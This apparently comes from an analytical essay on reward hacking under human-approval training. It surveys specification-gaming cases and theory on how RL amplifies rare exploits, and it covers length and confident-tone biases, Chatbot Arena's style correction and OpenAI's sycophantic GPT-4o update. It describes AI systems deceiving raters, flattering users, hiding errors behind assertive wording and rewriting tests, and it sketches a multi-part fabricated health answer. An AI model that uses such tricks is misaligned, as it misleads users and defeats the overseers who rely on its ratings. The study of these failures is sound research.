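The same hand placement worked on everyone who looked through that camera, so the trick wasn't tailored to the rater. It depended more on the camera's position than on anything in a judge's mind, and it had only one part, putting the hand in the right place. A careful check with a second camera would have exposed it, and a few painted lines were enough to correct it. Extra time alone might have helped less, because a longer look at the same flat picture doesn't supply the missing view. The size of the effect is unknown, but it was large enough for training to converge on the trick.

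*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits into four levels and describes a progression through them as models become more capable. It puts "camera-angle hacks" at the highest level, along with coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work, because both interfere with the channel through which people observe a system. But the levels classify exploits by what they target, not by how deep they are. The robot hand reached the top level in 2017 with a single simple movement, learned by a policy that had started out moving at random.

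### Unforeseen exploits and elaborate ones

These cases are good evidence that designers fail to anticipate exploits. Krcah closed one loophole and immediately opened another. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and it found a bug that raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug despite decades of play. Using human judges doesn't remove this difficulty, because whoever designs the rating task still has to anticipate what the judges will miss. For example, OpenAI added the white lines only after the robot hand had exploited their absence.

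The cases are much weaker evidence that exploits are elaborate. Lehman and colleagues point out that surprise depends on what the experimenter expected. A very simple trick can surprise an expert who was thinking about something else. They also observe that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" for evolution than doing the intended task. Flipping a block is easier than stacking it, and falling over is easier than walking. The robot hand hovered for the same reason. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which presumably favoured the most striking ones, yet most of the exploits are still simple.

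However, search without foresight can produce intricate results as well as crude tricks. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish between two signal frequencies. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on quirks of that particular chip. When he disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because they had been influencing it electromagnetically. The circuit was a valid solution to the task, so it isn't an example of specification gaming.

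All these systems were narrow, and most learned a single task from scratch. The robot hand's policy had no examples of deception to draw on, so training had to find even its one-part trick from random movement. A language model, by contrast, starts with the examples of deception in the text it learned from.

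## What reward training can reach from the model it starts with

A language model begins approval training with a far larger repertoire of behaviors than the robot hand had. Critics of the argument think this repertoire still limits what training can find, because reward can't strengthen a deception that the policy never samples. On this view, a long run of approval training does little more than make already common tricks more frequent.

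How much the objection rules out depends on how rare an exploit is at the start of training and how much reward it gets, and a formula relates the two.

### The ideal result of training

Developers who penalise drift from the starting model usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For each prompt $x$, training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes

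$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

as large as possible. Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the pressure towards reward, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Each response's original probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. A response with zero probability under the starting model therefore stays at zero. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability.

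Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact condition for a behaviour to spread. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the change in how often the behaviour occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

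Training makes the behaviour more common if and only if the behaviour covaries positively with the exponential weight among the starting model's own responses, whatever the reason for the covariance. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by the average weight of responses that show it, divided by the average weight of those that don't.

Under weak pressure, a behaviour spreads only if responses with it score higher on average than the rest. Under strong pressure, the exponential weight favours the highest-scoring responses so heavily that a few of them can make a behaviour spread despite a low average. Suppose that most of a starting model's deceptive answers are clumsy and score 0, but one in a hundred is skilful and scores 8, while every honest answer scores 1. The deceptive answers average 0.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of deception fall by about 8%, but with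 $\beta = 1$ they rise about elevenfold.

This complicates Christiano's suggestion that low reward for clumsy corruption would protect against skilful corruption. In the ideal result, it protects only while the pressure is weak. Real training may do better because the same parameters produce both kinds, so an update that discourages clumsy corruption may also discourage skilful corruption before the policy has sampled many examples of it.

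Developers can also apply a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, they draw N responses from the starting model and keep the one that scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove that this makes a behaviour more common when it is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses, and that a larger N gives more weight to the very highest scores. The selected response can show a behaviour only if at least one of the N responses does, so if a behaviour appears in one response in a thousand, best-of-16 can't raise its rate above 1.6%.

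To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As predicted, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The proofs assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so they predict the direction of change more reliably than its size.

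### One rare trick and one with five parts

Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's responses show some behaviour, and the behaviour's reward advantage multiplies its odds by $e^5$, about 148. After training, about 13% of responses show it. If the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, the share rises to 96%.

Multipliers like these can arise even when raters are only slightly fooled. An advantage of 0.4 points means that raters prefer the behaviour six times in ten, and with $\beta$ at about 12 this is enough for a factor of $e^5$. Rarity alone is therefore weak protection, because a slight but consistent bias in the raters can make a one-in-a-thousand behaviour fairly common, provided that training samples it often enough to reinforce it.

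An exploit might need five parts to work. For example, an answer about a health supplement might persuade the rater only if it includes an invented trial, a precise percentage, a made-up expert, a small concession to the sceptics and an anecdote about a patient. If each part appears independently in 10% of the starting model's responses to such questions, all five appear together in one in 100,000 responses. A training run that draws 10,000 samples then has about a 90% chance of never producing the full set, and so never rewarding it.

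The ideal formula does not account for this problem, because it reweights every possible response, while training has to find a response before it can reinforce it. If the full set multiplied its odds by $e^{15}$, the ideal policy would use it in 97% of responses, even if training never sampled it.

The result is very different if each part raises the reward on its own. A percentage, for example, makes an answer look more precise even without the invented trial, so training can make each part more common separately. Raising a part's frequency from 10% to 90% multiplies its odds by 81, which is less than $e^5$. Once all five parts are at 90%, they occur together in 59% of responses, and training never had to find the complete set by luck.

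In intermediate cases, the reward begins when some of the parts appear together. If any two are enough, training only has to find a particular pair, which occurs in 1% of responses, or about 100 times in the run. If the reward begins at four parts, a particular set of four appears about once. With these numbers, each additional part required before any reward makes the search ten times longer. The critics' objection therefore applies to exploits that need many parts before they earn any reward, and its strength depends on whether deep exploits are like this.

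### Digital organisms and stepping stones

Evolutionary biologists have long faced the same question about complex organs. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied it in digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete, like Ofria's programs that "played dead". The ancestor could only copy itself. Organisms that evolved to perform any of nine logical operations received extra energy to run and copy themselves, with more energy for harder operations.

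The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they agree. The researchers' shortest program for it took 19 instructions, and no organism got credit for a nearly correct output. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, even though the EQU-only populations produced more variants on average, about 21 million compared with 12 million.

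Other populations evolved with one or two of the simpler operations unrewarded, and 124 of 360 (34%) still reached EQU. The rate was 46% when every operation was rewarded, and the difference could be due to chance. So EQU needed rewards for some simpler operations, but not for any particular one. The successful populations reached it by many different routes.

The researchers traced one lineage completely. In that lineage, a single mutation produced a program that could perform EQU. Removing any one of 35 instructions would have destroyed that ability, and 22 of those instructions were also needed for simpler operations. Someone who saw only the finished program might well have concluded that it was too intricate to have arisen in small steps.

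Some of the steps were harmful when they occurred. In the lineage the researchers traced, the mutation just before EQU cut the organism's fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had that version of the program. When the researchers reversed the mutation, EQU disappeared. They found the same dependence on a harmful previous step in three of the 23 successful populations. Blind selection can therefore get past a brief drop in fitness if a lucky second change follows quickly. A language model can do something similar by producing both changes in one response.

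Lenski and colleagues chose a function that could be built from simpler useful ones, and they defend the choice by saying that evolutionary theory requires this. Nobody has checked whether approval training meets the same condition. Raters' habits determine whether the intermediate stages of a deception gain approval. Those stages probably do for the supplement answer, but probably not for a scheme that must first make the user anxious and unhappy with the conversation so that a later message can win their trust by reassuring them. If raters score each message separately, the message that upsets the user loses approval.

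### Whether rewards add abilities or amplify old ones

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about a closely related question: whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Most of the experiments use mathematics or programming, where a program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should do better on the first attempt, but the starting model should catch up given enough attempts.

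Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the starting models overtook the trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning as the number of attempts per problem grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered success within 256 attempts.

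Lucky guesses can't explain much of the starting model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also report, in *The Invisible Leash*, that trained models lost access to more problems than they gained. The title reflects the critics' view that the starting model limits what reward training can reach.

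In a smaller test, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model got wrong with its default answer before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which suggests that the "new" solutions were already within its reach. Elsewhere in the study, training for 2,000 more steps produced a modest but real gain in reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

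The best evidence on the other side comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They created a programming language, based on an old puzzle game about sorting robots, that no model could have seen before. On one family of these puzzles, the starting model never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs did not improve the model, as the critics would predict, because every attempt scored zero and there was nothing to reinforce.

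The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Training progressed at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no programs fully correct. When they switched back to rewarding only full success, the success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps or so, then rose abruptly until the model solved the whole family. Like Lenski's populations, the model mastered a hard task only after it had been rewarded for something easier. Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier project, ProRL, as evidence that training can extend a model's abilities on puzzles where it starts out weak.

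Several experiments test whether reward training can combine separate skills, as a multi-part exploit would require. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, one that rotates the string and one that changes its first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that required both, even with 64 attempts at each problem. After reward training, two of the models still solved none of them.

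The third model's success rate on the first attempt rose to 48%. Qu found that before training, this model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. A handful of lucky samples can therefore be enough to make a two-part task learnable.

A practical run may also draw many more samples than the 10,000 in the five-part example. Sun and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 48 prompts at every step. A thousand such steps would yield 768,000 responses, and a one-in-100,000 exploit would appear about eight times. An exploit with ten such parts, at one in ten billion, would still almost certainly not appear.

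Other results differ on what a model must already know before reward can teach it to combine skills. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions separately learned through reward to apply one to the output of the other. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that models learned new combinations through reward if they started with the component skills. When the starting model had instead memorised the combined task, it could match the reward-trained version within 32 attempts, so reward had only amplified what it could already do. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reward did not help models with the component skills solve longer chains of sub-problems unless they had already seen two-part examples. With those examples, they learned to solve chains of three to five parts.

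The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both find that simpler combinations help with harder ones. When *Composition-RL* (2026) added two-part problems to training, a model with 4 billion parameters went from 40% to 69% on three-part problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models playing an arithmetic game, in which they combine given numbers to reach a target, learned shallow, balanced calculations before deep, lopsided ones.

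A model that learns each part well often still fails to combine them, though. *OMEGA* (2025) rewarded pairs of mathematical skills on separate problems, and almost none of the gains carried over to problems that needed both. This is a reason to distrust the 59% in the worked example, which assumes that parts learned separately will appear together as often as expected by chance. But the comparison somewhat understates how easily exploits combine. A mathematical solution fails if its steps don't connect, whereas a made-up expert and a touching anecdote can each earn some approval in the same answer even if they are unrelated.

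Approval training also differs from most of these experiments in using graded scores, which favours deep exploits. A reward model scores a half-convincing answer above an unconvincing one, which is closer to Sun and colleagues' partial credit than to a reward for full success only. Training most clearly fails to leave the starting model's range in experiments that reward only full success. Graded scores don't guarantee progress, since Sun and colleagues' training also stalled on partial credit. Still, the failures in mathematics that critics cite involve a harsher kind of reward than raters supply.

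### How near manipulation already is

Even if reward training only amplified what the starting model can already do, the resulting exploits might still be deep, because the starting model has learned from the manipulation in human writing. A trained model that does no better than the starting model's best attempt may therefore manipulate as well as a skilled human.

The result of the five-part example depends heavily on the assumption that the parts occur independently. People who invent a trial usually also invent its percentages and quote an expert. Suppose that the first part still appears in 10% of responses, but that each of the other four appears half the time once the earlier ones are present. The full set then occurs in about 0.6% of responses, or some 62 times in 10,000 samples. Training could find and reinforce it directly, without first reinforcing partial versions. A deception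 that looks intricate may therefore be a single pattern that the starting model already produces.

The amplification results support this reply as much as they support the critics. Yue and colleagues showed that training readily makes rare successes common, and the method doesn't require those successes to be honest. But they measured correct solutions to checkable problems, not how often a starting model produces skilled deception when answering an ordinary question. Text about fraud may be plentiful in the training data and still have little influence on how a model explains a tax form. Policies trained with simulated users have learned manipulation quickly, which suggests that starting models are already close to this behavior in some settings.

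Developers can also change the starting model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. A developer who trains a starting model on another model's polished answers may pass on that model's exploits along with its skills, and approval training would then have more exploits to select from.

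This reply doesn't establish a short route to exploits that no human writer has used. Training would need small rewarded steps or luck to find a trick that depends on an unknown quirk of human attention. If "as effective as a manipulator's" means a human manipulator, the starting model's limits are weak protection, but they protect better against methods of persuasion that go beyond anything people have written down.

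### Behaviour that spreads because it accompanies quality

The stepping-stone argument assumes that each intermediate step has to increase reward by itself. But under the covariance theorem, a behaviour spreads if it tends to appear in responses that score well for other reasons. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) deliberately built such a correlation into its starting model. When a prompt contained "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't.

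The judge in most of their experiments was another language model, GPT-4.1, which ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the good answers were the ones that contained the keyword, so 41% of the resulting comparisons favoured an answer with it over one without, while only 0.1% went the other way. In a survey with human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

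A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's comparisons learned to reward the word itself, scoring the "AI" version higher in 77% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, while best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%. Best-of-N selection also amplified all nine of the other biases tested, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation.

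Better reward models did not solve the problem. Four reward models from elsewhere gave higher scores to answers without the keyword, yet best-of-N selection with them still made the keyword more common, because they also gave higher scores to good answers, which contained it more often. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the keyword equally good, the effect vanished. With only a slight difference in quality, best-of-16 still tripled the keyword's frequency, from 11% to 33%. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model eventually suppressed the keyword, but the answers also improved more slowly.

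The keyword didn't make the judges approve of anything, so it isn't strictly a rater exploit. It spread because comparisons record which answer people chose but not why. The experiment also depended on a starting model that the researchers had engineered, and they leave open whether such a link arises naturally. Part of the effect survived without the engineering. When they trained an ordinary model against a reward model fitted to the skewed comparisons, the keyword rate rose from 10% to 21%, and a second model's rose from 11% to 15%.

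Part of a multi-part exploit can therefore become common before it is useful. Something comparable happened with Lenski's organisms. Of the 111 steps that led to EQU in the lineage the researchers traced, 48 had no effect on fitness and 18 were harmful, and most of the harmful ones may have survived by accompanying beneficial changes. Which behaviors spread this way in a model depends on chance features of the starting model, so there is usually no reason to expect them to be the parts of a working deception. Manipulation may be an exception, because people who persuade for a living tend to write well, and a model that learned from them may use their methods most often in its most fluent answers.

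## Length, formatting and confident tone

Length is the clearest example of a feature that accompanies quality. A careful answer is usually longer than a careless one, so people comparing answers favour length along with care. Training can reinforce length from the start, because any starting model already writes both long and short answers. If critics are right that approval training mostly finds shallow tricks, features like length should account for much of the increase in reward.

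### How much of the gain came from longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured that share in models that are now several generations out of date. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical questions, and artificial comparisons of chatbot dialogues. Answers grew longer in all three. On the general questions, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments).

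To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each band. Improvements unrelated to length should appear within the bands. On the general questions, such improvements made up only 2% of the total gain in reward. The share was 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

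They then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored an answer only by how close its length was to a target. On the general questions, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and a policy trained with the real reward model beat it in 58%. In the other two settings, the length rule did slightly better than the reward model.

Length alone doesn't explain these wins. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the kept answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained on length, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length therefore changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition and pushed the policy towards fuller description.

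The reward models were the main source of the problem. The reward model for general questions correctly predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced its training data to remove the link between length and preference, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

This is strong evidence that training raises reward in the easiest way available. It is weaker evidence about people, because language models simulating human annotators, rather than humans, compared the final answers. Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves favour length.

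### Errors that confident wording hides

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested human evaluators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five models of the time write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs authoritative and persuasive, and others cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers themselves annotated a sample of 300 outputs to estimate the true error rate.

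| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse of the correct order. They caught at most 9% of the faulty assertive outputs, 21% of the faulty ordinary ones and 57% of the faulty cautious ones, even assuming that every error they marked was real.

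The researchers spread their 300 outputs over five styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), so each rate is based on a few dozen outputs. They also concede that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, which may explain their lower true error rate. But their length doesn't explain why crowdworkers marked more errors in them than in the others.

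Answers with more confident wording also got higher ratings. Assertiveness scores correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although good answers may just sound more assured.

Hosking and colleagues' experiment shows that this exploit works on people, but they have much less evidence that approval training finds it. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. The researchers call this result preliminary, and it doesn't establish that approval training finds the exploit, because the models differed in many other ways.

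### Style and votes in Chatbot Arena

A much larger body of human judgments comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models.

In August 2024, the site introduced a statistical correction for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. Each model $A$ has a strength $\beta_A$, and the correction adds terms for the differences in style between two answers:

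$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The four $z$ terms compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, $z$ is the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The site estimates the strengths $\beta$ and the style weights $\gamma$ together from all the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would explain, the weight on length rises, and models that usually write long answers get less credit for their wins.

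The rankings changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B moved up. On the site's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest weight of the four features.

GPT-4o-mini had advantages besides style. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted its distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused somewhat too many requests. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct, and the correction would treat part of that real advantage as style.

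Arena later corrected for emoji and emotional tone as well. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers had also beaten neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them for fun.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models. Its announcement, which the blogger Zvi quotes, advertised a score of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, but Meta released a different version to the public. The site then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this model "to optimize for human preference". When they added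 the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

This fits the critics' prediction well. Meta optimised a model for people's votes, and the result stood out for its length, formatting and cheerfulness. But it isn't a clean test of blind selection, because Meta's staff may have chosen the chatty style themselves, and the two versions may have differed in other ways that voters noticed.

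### Faults that only the reward model has

Some of the crudest exploits on record appear in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy to find answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the best reward models available. Its successful answers included text with no punctuation and text with random words inserted in the middle. A human rater would mark these down at once, so they are not evidence of how easily people are fooled, and fresh human ratings correct this kind of failure.

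Length also belongs partly to this kind. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people on the same pairs of answers. To make each pair, they had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so the two versions differed in little else. Three people judged each pair and had to explain their choices.

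The reward models scored the padded version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. For unnecessary jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. But people preferred the version with a list about as often as the reward models scored it higher, in roughly nine pairs out of ten.

People dislike padding, but length was the strongest influence on votes on Chatbot Arena. The difference is probably that longer answers on the site usually have more content, while Bharadwaj and colleagues' longer answers had only more words. Voters on the site don't always choose the longer answer either. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 contests from the site in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and at least as heavily formatted.

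A reward model can learn "longer is better" from people who wanted more detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern for jargon in their reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight preference could easily have arisen because better answers tended to be more technical.

Developers have since tried to remove the bias towards length, and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, giving each model a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer to every problem. The oldest model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones penalised it, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A policy trained against those newer models would learn to be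 brief, so the trick a policy learns depends heavily on the reward model used to train it.

The bias towards confidence has been more persistent. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Putting the same phrase before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in answers about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised sound answers, a language model introduced one fault into each without changing its length or structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. When the faulty answer lacked the proper caveats, eight reward models preferred the sound version between 21% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. Matching answers for length therefore doesn't prevent reward models from making these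 mistakes, but the researchers didn't test whether ordinary raters would make them too.

Of the three features, confident tone is the best-supported exploit of human raters. It hides errors from people, and reward models give confident answers higher scores. Padding mostly exploits reward models. A well-chosen list may be easier to read, in which case raters aren't wrong to prefer it.

### How deep these tricks are

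All three tricks involve almost no tailoring to the rater. A policy can write at length, add headings and sound certain without any information about the rater. The closest case to tailoring is the reward for harsh answers when users ask for insults, which only requires the policy to respond to the prompt.

Each trick also has only one part, so training can strengthen it gradually without first hitting on a lucky combination.

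Voters can see a response's length and formatting, although they may not realise how much these features sway them. They can also see its confident tone, but not the errors beneath it, and the tone seems to make people less likely to look for those errors. This makes confident tone a more concealed exploit than the other two.

People rejected padding when they had to compare two similar answers and give reasons, so even a modest check is enough to catch it. Crowdworkers missed errors in confident prose even though they were allowed to search the web, but the researchers found those errors without special tools. Raters who look up every claim have little need to rely on tone.

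This trick has only one part, but its effect is large. The instruction to sound assertive halved the number of errors that crowdworkers marked, even though the true error rate rose. If "as effective as a manipulator's" refers only to how many mistakes get through, this trick is already quite effective.

### Whether researchers only notice the shallow ones

A defender of the original argument can object that researchers find shallow tricks because those are the ones they know how to count. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes among its measures of bias the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in an answer, which a computer can quickly count across a million answers. Nobody has a script that counts misleading examples, and a convincing misleading example would look like quality in any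 dataset of human preferences.

Chatbot Arena's correction subtracts only the effects of the features on its list, so anything else that sways voters remains in a model's estimated strength. If a model won votes with subtle falsehoods, those votes would still count as ability.

Singhal and colleagues' method is less exposed to the objection because it divides up the whole gain instead of looking for particular tricks. On the general questions, only 2% of the gain was left for anything that worked at equal length, known or unknown, so hidden exploits that add no length can account for very little of it. But a false example or a soothing explanation adds words, so the method would count its effect as length. This is a real possibility, because the policy trained only on length changed in other ways too. In the other two settings, the share left over was large enough to include both real improvement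 and unidentified exploits.

There is also some direct evidence that the uncounted biases are harder to remove. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to a bias, then subtracted it. This reduced the biases about length and expressions of uncertainty with little loss of accuracy. It failed for agreement with the user's mistakes because it also removed agreement when the user was right.

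Using a more general statistical test, they also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. Simple counts would not reveal this bias. Its effect was small on average, explaining about 1% of the variation in reward rankings, but it explained 4–16% for some individual models. If developers keep removing the biases they can count, the remaining ones will increasingly be those that simple counts miss.

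These studies could have missed deep exploits, but that isn't evidence that such exploits exist. A count of the wrong answers that evaluators accept would include errors hidden by methods nobody has named. Hosking and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on a small scale, but they produced the confident tone by instructing the model, not by approval training. Testing the critics' claim properly requires the same count before and after approval training.

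## Flattery and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Agreeing with users' mistakes was the bias that Fein and colleagues could not remove from reward models without also removing agreement with users who were right. This bias is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts or the quality of the work justify. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI then described how it had trained and tested this version, so the episode is an unusually well-documented case of approval training going wrong in a widely used product.

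### What changed in training

The update was to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. OpenAI explained what happened in a short post the week after the release, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and another measures whether users like it. The developers decide how much weight each gets. For the April update, they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also made changes to memory and used fresher data.

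Adding a signal can reverse what training rewards, even if the other signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the users' signal scores it 2 points above. Training discourages flattery when the users' signal has less than half the weight of the main one, and encourages it when the weight is higher. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's own explanation of the update has the same form.

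The result went beyond compliments. OpenAI reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How the update passed its tests

Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of a small number of users who got the new version with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user data and released it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

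OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidates and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and that its praise was excessive.

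OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. In either account, a few specialists noticed something that the metrics had not shown.

HH therefore went through two rounds of selection. Training strengthened whatever behavior earned reward, and the company then picked the candidate that users liked best and returned to most. The second round resembles the Obama campaign's choice of canvassing scripts, although it was not entirely blind, because some employees suspected why HH was winning.

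### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI states as fact that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that it included a new reward signal from users' ratings, and that none of the launch tests checked for sycophancy. It is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

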